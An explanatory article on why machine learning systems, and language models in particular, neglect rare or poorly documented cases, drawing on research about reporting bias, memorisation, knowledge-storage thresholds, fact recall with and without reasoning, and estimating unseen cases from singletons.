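# How learning systems handle rare and poorly documented cases, and whether they can correct their own neglect of them

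## What it means to underweight a rare or poorly documented case

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers collect a large set of examples, such as photographs or text, called the training data. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit those examples. The resulting program is called a model. Spam filters, translation software, chatbots and some weather forecasts work this way.

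Some situations appear in training data millions of times, others once, and many never. Whether models neglect the scarce ones depends on what "scarce" and "neglect" mean, and each word can mean several things.

### Rare in the world, rare in the record

A rare case seldom occurs, while a poorly documented case has few records to learn from, however often it occurs. Plane crashes, for example, are rare but heavily documented. A language with a million speakers may have very little written text, even though people use it constantly.

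Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), measured the difference by comparing the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occurred in about a trillion words of web text from around that year. The last column here is simple division.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
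|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The comparison is rough because web text also mentions crashes from other years, other countries and films. Still, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and no obvious correction would close a gap that large.

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for such a mismatch between the world and its description in text. In the same text, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed". A program that extracted general claims from written sources derived the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. This happens because people leave out what the reader already knows and dwell on what is interesting. *Event knowledge in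 large language models* (2022) notes that anything that learns from text therefore learns from a source in which likely events are under-represented and unlikely ones over-represented. A system that took its frequencies straight from text would give too much weight to plane crashes and too little to breathing.

A case can be poorly documented for different reasons, and more data helps with only some of them. Sometimes the material exists but nobody has gathered enough of it. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models that learn from images paired with text, and found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples brought larger gains for languages with little text than for those with plenty. In other cases, nearly everyone leaves the information out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point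 out that a person posting a photograph will write "at the game today!" and will not count the people in it or say who is standing behind what. Any picture of two objects contains a spatial relation, but they estimated that expressions such as "left of" or "under" actually describe one in only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of them.

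Kamath and colleagues then tested models on spatial relations, counting, negation and time. Open-source models fell on average 54 points behind people, except where their training included data made for such skills. Larger models, more data and more languages did not fix this, because caption writers keep omitting the same things. Asking people for the missing information did help. The instructions for two newer datasets produced two to three times as much counting and spatial description as those for an older one, using the same photographs.

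Records of AI failures have the same defect. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, depends on press coverage, almost all of it in English, and that the press favors surprising and controversial stories. The database is therefore a skewed basis for estimating how often systems fail on unusual cases.

### The long tail in numbers

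In a Zipf distribution, the *k*-th most common kind of item has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. Many real collections roughly follow this pattern. If there are a million kinds of item (words, species, questions that people ask), each one's share of all occurrences is 1/*k* divided by the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, which is about 14.39. The most common item then accounts for about 7% of all occurrences, and the top 1,000 together account for 52% (7.49/14.39). The other 999,000 items share the remaining 48%, although the item in position 500,000 turns up only once in about 7.2 million occurrences.

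Those 999,000 items are the long tail, meaning the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of all cases.

Now consider how training usually works. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its average error over the examples. Suppose the model is always wrong about item 500,000, and some adjustment would make it always right. The average error falls by one part in 7.2 million. An adjustment that improves accuracy on the most common item by a single percentage point lowers the average 5,000 times as much. If the model has limited room or limited training time, the common item will win that contest, and it will win against nearly every item in the tail taken singly. But a model that got the whole tail wrong would be wrong 48% of the time. (Engineers can change the sum by reweighting the training data, so that a mistake on a scarce case counts for more.)

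### Three standards, three verdicts

A system underweights a case when it gives the case less probability, accuracy or attention than some standard requires. People who complain that a system neglects rare cases often don't say which standard they mean, and at least three are in use.

One standard for judging whether a system underweights a case is how often the case actually occurs. If a flood comes one year in a hundred, a forecast of 1% is correct, even in the year the flood arrives. Calibration is the agreement between stated or implied probabilities and how often things turn out true. By this standard, a system underweights the flood only if it assigns it too low a probability, such as 0.1%. Calibration is very hard to check for extremely rare events. An observer needs several million observations to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk by counting.

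Another standard is accuracy on the case once it has come up. Someone who asks about an obscure village needs the right answer about that village, however few people ask. Average scores are a poor guide to this. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 194 public models that connect images with text. It measured how closely a ranking of the models by size agreed with a ranking by performance, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figure was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, 0.48 on a test containing one misleading association, and 0.05 on a test with several at once. A model's size is therefore some guide to its average performance, but almost none to its performance when there are several misleading associations. The size and quality of the training data correlated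 more consistently with accuracy on the worst-served group of images. Because the models differ in many ways at once, these correlations cannot show what a change in size alone would do.

The remaining standard for judging whether a case is underweighted is how much is at stake. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, gives an example in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from his book in the magazine Nautilus. In a set of a trillion numbers, nearly all are small, but 1,000 are around 100 trillion, which is enough to make the average 100,000. Someone who does not know this estimates the average by sampling. The estimate is about 100 after ten draws and nearer 1,000 after a thousand or so. By a million draws a larger number has turned up and the estimate is 10,000, where it stays quite steady up to a billion draws. Then one of the 1,000 largest numbers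 appears and the estimate jumps to 100,000.

Levesque asks the reader to treat each number as the deaths in one year from a new technology, meant to deal with a problem that now kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulated years the technology looks like a clear improvement, but the next draw makes it look like a disaster. The numbers are deliberately unrealistic (he admits that nothing could kill 100 trillion people), but the difficulty they illustrate is real. How often something happens does not indicate how bad it is, so this standard needs a judgement of harm from outside the data.

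Standards for weighting a rare case can conflict. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast signals house fires far more often than they happen, but most people would rather have it than one that sounds only when a fire is certain.

### Why a learner may need to memorise what it has seen once

Modern classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the best possible learner has to do this when data have a long tail. This conflicts with the traditional statistical advice to be wary of singletons, examples that appear exactly once. The advice is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model that fits every oddity in its data picks up noise along with the pattern and then does worse on new cases.

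His argument needs a definition of memorising. Take a dataset *S* and one of its examples, an image *x* with the label *y*. Train on the whole dataset many times over (training involves some chance) and note how often the resulting model gives *x* the label *y*. Then remove that one example, train again many times, and note how often the model gives the label now. The difference is the degree of memorisation:

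$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{model from } S \text{ gives } x \text{ the label } y] - \Pr[\text{model from } S \text{ without } (x,y) \text{ gives } x \text{ the label } y]$$

If the model labels an example correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 10% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.85. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the value passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. An ordinary photograph of a robin scores near zero because the model could have learned to label it from the other robin photographs.

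Each category in the data can be viewed as a mixture of many subpopulations. "Bird", for example, includes different species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. These subpopulations differ greatly in frequency, so a dataset of *n* examples will contain hundreds from some, exactly one from others, and none from still others.

A singleton may come from a subpopulation whose frequency is around 1 in *n*. Feldman calls such an example atypical, and memorising it improves accuracy because more examples from that subpopulation will appear at about the same rate. A singleton may instead be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that another member will practically never appear, and memorising it gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases. A learner given the true frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy, but no learner has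 them, so the only way to keep the atypical examples is to memorise the outliers as well.

The price of refusing can be calculated. Let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. Feldman proves that

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong})$$

For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples from their subpopulations. The expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once, τ₁, is about 0.47/*n*, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. If there are ten equally likely labels, a model that only guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong and loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best achievable error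 in this setting is about 15%, and memorising cannot reduce it because all of it comes from subpopulations that never appeared in the data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the total share of these unseen subpopulations from the number of singletons.

The result also holds when some labels are wrong. As long as the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, fitting it is the best choice, even though the system will sometimes fit an incorrect label.

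A good deal has to hold for all this to apply:

- The learner has no information about which particular subpopulations are common, beyond the general shape of the distribution.
- The labels of many singletons are hard to work out from the rest of the data. If whales and fish followed one simple rule, the learner could use the rule and would have nothing to memorise.
- All members of a subpopulation share a label, and what the model predicts for one member tends to carry over to the others. Feldman calls this coupling. He proves it for some simple methods and only argues that it is likely for neural networks.
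- A substantial share of the data lies in subpopulations with frequencies near 1 in *n*. Without them, ignoring singletons costs almost nothing.

The theorem also concerns classification, where each example has one label. It does not directly cover a model that writes paragraphs.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the prediction on standard image collections. Removing the memorised examples from the training data lowered accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs in which one memorised training image helped the model classify one similar-looking test image but had little effect on others. The theory requires such pairs to exist, so finding them is strong support for it, at least for images.

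Limiting memorisation can raise error more in a small group than in a large one. Feldman considers a population with five-sixths of its members in one group and one-sixth in another, each group containing 5,000 subpopulations, and 60,000 examples in all. He then caps memorisation at one half for both groups. Compressing a model, or training it so that no individual's record can influence it much, might have the same effect. Error rises by about 1.5 percentage points in the large group and 3.5 in the small one, because more of the small group's subpopulations have only one or two examples.

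Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing accounts, including Feldman's, do not separate valid but unusual examples from errors. Feldman can fairly answer that a single example does not contain enough information to separate them. The objection still matters in practice, because a method that suppresses memorised errors, say to protect privacy, will also discard valid but unusual examples. Telling them apart would require something more than the raw data, such as an expert's review.

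### Putting memorised pieces together

Feldman argues that memorising one odd bird helps with similar odd birds. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising can also help with combinations that no training example resembles.

Their theory deals with a linear model, which can be compared to working out prices from shopping bills. Each training example is a basket of goods with only the total price attached. Bread and milk appear often, so the model can infer their prices. Saffron appears once, in a basket with bread and milk, so its price is the total minus the known prices. Truffles appear once in another basket and can be priced in the same way. The model can then price a basket of saffron and truffles, even though no training basket contained both. This method depends on most baskets containing at most one unfamiliar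 item, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds when frequencies fall off steeply enough. If the totals contain random errors, so do the inferred prices, and the errors add up as a basket gains more items seen only once.

They then tried neural networks on a similar task. Each example consisted of three small images, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to give the sum of their values. They added ten characters from other alphabets to the training data, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing only once. Every test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. They trained each of four network designs twice, once in the ordinary way, which led to memorising, and once with a strong penalty on large parameters, which discouraged it. The figures are errors on the test examples, so lower is better.

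| Design | With memorising | Memorising discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each image separately, adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Reads separately, combines with one trained layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Reads separately, combines with two trained layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the three images from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorising made a large difference for the designs that read each image separately. The design that mixed the images also memorised its training data almost perfectly, but gained nothing from it. A network's ability to use a memorised example evidently depends on its design.

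This is an early result on small networks, and the test is a bit easier than it sounds. The test examples reused the same ten character images as the training data, so the networks had to combine familiar images but didn't have to recognise new drawings of the characters. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorising can do harm, for example when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to coincide with another feature.

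### Data, evaluation and generalisation

When a system fails on a scarce case, or seems to cope with it, there are three separate things to find out.

A large dataset can still contain few or no examples of a particular case. LAION has billions of captions, but hardly any describe one object as being to the left of another.

Evaluation on a random sample can miss a model's failure on a rare item. If testers draw 10,000 items at random from the Zipf distribution above, the item in position 500,000 will appear in about one test out of 720. In the other 719, the model's average score will be the same whether it handles that item perfectly or not at all. Levesque's sampler was still wrong after a billion draws.

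Generalisation is whether what a model learned from common cases carries over to other cases. It matters most for an out-of-distribution case, one unlike anything in the training data. Neither a full dataset nor a careful test guarantees it. The network that mixed its three images had all ten characters in its data, and it still failed in the way the test was designed to catch.

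## Obscure facts in language models

A language model is a learning system that produces text. In its main training stage, called pre-training, it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents from the tokens before it. The model learns facts in the process, because storing where Dante was born helps it continue the words "Dante was born in". Facts are a good place to start studying the long tail because researchers can count how often each one appears in the training text.

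### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and picked out one name from each question and one from its answer. If the question is which city Dante was born in, the names are Dante and Florence. They then counted the documents mentioning both names in the training data of several open models. To do this, they used entity linking software, which works out which person, place or thing a phrase refers to, so that "Alighieri" counts as Dante. Running the software over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

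The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counts of documents that mention just one of the names are easier to make, but they predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither name's own count was correlated with accuracy, so more text about Florence apparently doesn't help a model learn which obscure poets were born there.

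The accuracy of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents in its training data to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

Questions about obscure things are not harder in themselves, at least for someone who has the relevant text. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at how well people had done on Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

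They also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, first on all of C4, a large collection of web text. For the second run, they chose 100 questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained from scratch. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the shorter training made the second model slightly worse overall, which may explain a small part of the drop. Even so, this experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation.

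More text of the same kind would probably not help models much with obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that a collection five times as large usually brings only small gains. Text from other sources may not help much either, because facts that are rare in one of the five collections they compared tend to be rare in the others. The rank correlations between the collections' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

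BLOOM's accuracy on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a figure of one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because the BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of only about 300 and extending the trend leaves out improvements from anything except size.

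Retrieval, or looking up documents when the question is asked, was far more effective. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply and was highest on the rarest questions, the same pattern as in people. In a more realistic test, they used BM25, a simple search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the model the top three passages. This also raised accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all on rare facts. The search was slightly worse at finding passages about rare things, so retrieval reduces the problem but doesn't quite remove it.

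### Why a model may store nothing about a rare fact

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) summarises a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that language models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Grammar, style and everything else that helps to predict text also take up this limited capacity, which leaves less for facts.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition by training models on ordinary web text mixed with short biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random so that the model could not guess them. They counted a fact as memorised if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

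A language model can memorise almost none of the biographies in its training text until they make up a large enough share of it. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, was still near zero at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still memorised almost none.

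Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the space it fills. The mathematics is short. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over the training text. Suppose its loss on web text falls with its capacity *M* according to a power law, as experiments usually find:

$$\text{loss on web text} = C + A \cdot M^{-\alpha}$$

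Here *C*, *A* and α are constants. One more bit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by about *AαM*^−(α+1), the slope of that curve. One more bit spent on a fact lowers the loss by *f*, the frequency with which the fact comes up. If biographies are a small part of the mixture, a model that minimises its average loss will start to store the fact only when

$$f > \frac{A\alpha}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

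Below this threshold, the model reduces its error more by using each bit of capacity for something else, so it stores nothing about the fact even if it has ample room for it. Facts of equal frequency cross the threshold together, which explains the sudden jumps. The threshold also explains why repetition made so little difference, since longer training repeats the web text too and leaves each fact's share of the data unchanged. Feldman argued that failing to memorise rare examples increases a model's error. On this account, a model with limited capacity still leaves them out because using that capacity for something else reduces its error more.

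Larger models store rarer facts. Gu and colleagues tested a prediction of how fast the threshold frequency, below which a model does not store a fact, falls as model size *M* grows. They estimated α at 0.283 from the web-text loss, so the threshold should be proportional to *M* to the power −1.283. In tests on 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency, they measured a power of −1.152, which means that a model ten times as large stores facts about 14 times as rare. They found roughly the same pattern in three families of public models, using 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata (a database of facts) and visits to Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for frequency.

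The theory describes an ideal learner that has trained for long enough. Real collections contain facts of very different difficulty, each with its own threshold, and Gu and colleagues accept that the jumps may then blur. This is probably why Kandpal and colleagues saw accuracy rise smoothly with document count, since an average over thousands of questions can rise gradually even if each fact has a sharp cutoff.

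If the account is right, engineers can help a model learn facts by repeating each one more often, without giving facts a larger share of the text. One way is to discard some facts. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues discarded three-quarters of them and repeated the rest more often, it answered 23.5% of all the questions correctly. Keeping 56% raised this to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% lowered it to nearly zero. A drawback of this method is that someone must choose which people to leave out of the training data. Another way is to state facts in fewer words. Gu and colleagues compressed real Wikipedia biographies into short lines giving a name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the originals. When the lines amounted to 30% of the originals' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

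### Encoding and recall

We can't tell from a wrong answer whether a model lacks the fact or has it but can't produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two cases. They use "encoding" to mean that a fact is stored in the model's parameters, and "recall" to mean that the model can produce it when asked.

They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten prompts:

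- The article's own text, stopping just before the bassist's name, for the model to continue.
- The same text again, but ending in a question about the bassist.
- Two direct questions, one close to the article's wording and one casual, which ask for the bassist and give no article text.
- Two reverse questions, again in different wordings, which name the bassist and ask for the band.
- A multiple-choice version of each of these four questions.

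A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Calderon and colleagues collected eight and graded each prompt *q* by

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

leaving out evasive or partly right answers. They count a fact as encoded if *g* exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two prompts that include the article's text. They count it as recalled if *g* exceeds 0.5 on all four open questions, direct and reverse. The reasoning is that producing a fact once is enough to show that the model has stored it, whereas knowledge ought to survive a change of wording or direction.

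The researchers ran 13 models with and without thinking, the intermediate text that a language model generates before its final answer. They always measured encoding without thinking, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had not stored. One of the 13, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also built most of the test and graded the answers. On a sample of 4,160 answers, its grades matched those of a rival company's grader 98.2% of the time.

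These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts. Google makes Gemini and Gemma, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded, never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
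| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they cannot recall some of those they encode, amounting to 26–34% of all the facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the strongest models more than storage does. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encodes fewer than 95% of the facts and is also worse at recall.

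They also conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts but doesn't necessarily help it recall them. Their figures seem to show a clearer benefit to recall. Gemma3-1B directly recalls about 6% of the facts it encodes, and Gemma3-27B about 47%. The share of all facts that are stored but not recalled still grows with size in this family, mainly because the larger model stores so many more.

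Rare facts show the difference between storage and recall most clearly. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most visited fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |

Multiplying the rows shows that the model directly recalls about 60% of all the facts from unpopular pages and 84% of those from popular ones. The 60% would rise to only 63% if the model stored unpopular facts as reliably as popular ones but recalled them no better, and to 80% if it recalled them as well as popular ones but stored no more. Smaller models are different. Gemma3-4B, for example, has a much larger gap in encoding between popular and unpopular facts, as one would expect if many of the facts fall below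 its storage threshold.

Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points on unpopular pages, where direct recall was weakest, and by 11.3 points on popular ones. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from 21.4 points to 12.5 (the slight difference from the table comes from rounding).

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Models also have trouble recalling facts in reverse. Earlier researchers found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot identify A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but the reverse questions for only 74%. Thinking reduced the difference from 9 points to 2.

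The gap between direct and reverse questions almost disappears in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and fail only to produce the answer in one of them.

The multiple-choice results don't show that a model has learned the link between a band and its bassist in both directions. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model that can only go from the band to the bassist could try each band in turn and see which one leads to Bobby Paterson. Some of the wrong options are also easy to rule out. The reverse question about Paterson asks which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. The results do show that a model can recognise an answer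 that it cannot produce, which is useful to know when deciding how to test it.

### Testing the conclusion about recall

The main comparison between encoding and recall uses a different rule for each. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two prompts, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that was equally good at both, with an independent 90% chance of success on every prompt and question, would pass the encoding test for 99% of facts but the recall test for only 66%.

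The rules can also distort the comparison between popular and unpopular facts. If each prompt succeeded independently, with a 96% chance for popular facts and 89% for unpopular ones, the lenient rule would put encoding at 99.8% and 98.8%, and the strict rule would put recall at 85% and 63%. These recall figures almost exactly match Gemini-3-Pro's. The seven-point difference per prompt would shrink to one point in encoding and grow to 22 in recall. In reality, a model that fails one question about a fact is likely to fail the others too, so the true distortion must be smaller, but there is surely some.

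Lenient scoring also makes failure look rare in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on little-known facts. Many of its questions have several right answers, and the three strongest models failed to give even one verified answer only 2.19–2.65% of the time.

About half of the shortfall comes from reverse questions. Under the four-question rule, GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of the facts it encodes, but it would fail on 17% if only the two direct questions counted. Both encoding prompts test only the direct link, from the band to the bassist. Calderon and colleagues left out a reverse version because the article's text would often give the answer away. When they repeated the analysis without restricting it to encoded facts, reverse questions were still harder. But a model that fails a reverse question may never have stored the reverse link, which would make the failure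 one of storage rather than recall.

Part of the gap survives these objections, since GPT-5 passes the same strict test for another 21.5% of the facts when thinking is turned on. It has no documents to consult, so the answers must come from its parameters, whether it recalls them or works them out from other things stored there. Calderon and colleagues have evidence that thinking helps mainly through recall. When models trained to think failed to recall a fact directly, thinking produced the right answer for 40–65% of the encoded facts and fewer than 20% of the others.

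Earlier work on "hidden knowledge", reviewed in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), also found models that scored the correct answer above every alternative but did not generate it even after many attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* proposes a simpler test, which gives the model only the first token of the answer. To allow for lucky guesses, it compares the result with results from the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type to which the model assigned equal probability. This test relies on far less context than WikiProfile's encoding prompts, which give the model about 100 words of the original article.

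Doubts remain about what counts as rare. Calderon and colleagues call page visits an imperfect proxy for how often a fact appears in text, and they expect a direct count to show an even stronger pattern. But visits measure a page's popularity, and a popular page can contain an obscure fact. Kandpal and colleagues found that, for the rarest pairs, how often one name appeared did not predict accuracy, and page visits may have the same weakness.

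Every fact in WikiProfile also comes from Wikipedia, which companies are likely to favour when they choose training text. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall, and discarded any fact whose questions a web search could not settle. Even the least visited pages in the test are well documented compared with a village council's minutes or a family's history. The result that strong models encode nearly everything holds for the openings of Wikipedia pages, and Calderon and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other sources. Gu and colleagues' threshold still implies that models do not encode facts that appear below some frequency in training. For facts that appear exactly once in training, there is a proven lower bound on the errors of a well-calibrated model that always answers.

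### How thinking helps recall

Intermediate text helps with arithmetic because a model can write down one step and build on it, but it's less obvious why it should help a model remember a king's name. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to find out why in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested three models with thinking switched on and off, which kept the stored knowledge the same. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult set of factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates.

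Researchers measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for up to 100 answers. Thinking raised this score for every model on both question sets, and the advantage often grew as *k* increased. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, thinking nearly doubled the score on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of *k*. This suggests that thinking brings up answers the model would otherwise hardly ever produce. Thinking did not help more on questions that require several steps, so breaking a question into parts is unlikely to be the main explanation, although there were too few such questions for a firm comparison.

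Another possibility is that the model benefits from the extra computation, whatever the intermediate text contains. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more processing. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole improvement. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and no length of filler matched real thinking.

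Gekhman and colleagues found that the thinking a model writes before answering often lists related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Perhaps recalling the first nine made the tenth easier to recall, an effect that Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming.

To test that idea, the researchers extracted the facts from the thinking text and removed any that gave away the answer. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model did much better than it did with meaningless text of similar length. In one example, it named the tenth king when the prompt listed nine kings, but named the seventh when the prompt contained meaningless text instead. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking text with the list of facts, while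 leaving thinking mode on, worked as well as full thinking and used far less computation.

The model generates these helpful facts itself, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, against 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain the difference, but even among attempts at the same question, those with false facts were wrong more often.

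In a simulation, choosing only attempts whose stated facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This selection depends on web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead. The finding may therefore be more useful for training, where engineers could reward a model for stating true facts in its reasoning.

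The experiments on how thinking works used only Gemini-2.5-Flash and did not sort questions by rarity. Their findings fit the WikiProfile results well but may not hold for every model. Calderon and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, more likely to give a correct answer at least once but less consistent. Thinking also takes time and costs money on every question, and models cannot reliably detect which questions require it.

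### Training a model to recall

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four models trained to think, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The models don't need this instruction for mathematics and coding, but the comparison showed that they don't do their best thinking for recall by default. Reinforcement learning, which makes correct answers more likely by rewarding them, improved their recall. Calderon and colleagues also mention a remedy at the pre-training stage, adding questions and answers that the model has written itself.

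*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to direct recall. A model's usual answer can be wrong while the right one is among its low-probability alternatives. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the usual methods of generating text often cut off the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent, and the correct token for a rare fact may be among them. Rewarding the model when it occasionally gives the right answer can make that answer its usual one, without teaching it anything new. If the model never produces the fact, there is nothing to reward, and the fact has to come from new training text or from retrieval.

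## Facts seen once in training: guessing and abstaining

A language model can't recall a fact that appears nowhere in its training text, however long it reasons. It can only guess or decline to answer. How often this happens depends on how many questions concern missing facts. Turing's method estimates that number from the training data alone by counting singletons, the facts that appear exactly once.

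### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Suppose a birdwatcher records ten birds in a wood: four robins, three blackbirds, a wren, a heron and an owl. The wren, heron and owl are singletons, each the only record of its species. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is the share of records that are singletons, 3/10 or 30%.

To see why this works, we can remove each record in turn and check whether its species appears among the other nine. A robin's does, because three other robins remain, but the wren's, the heron's and the owl's do not. The removed bird is new in three cases out of ten, so the next bird should be new about as often. The birdwatcher can make this estimate without knowing how many species live in the wood.

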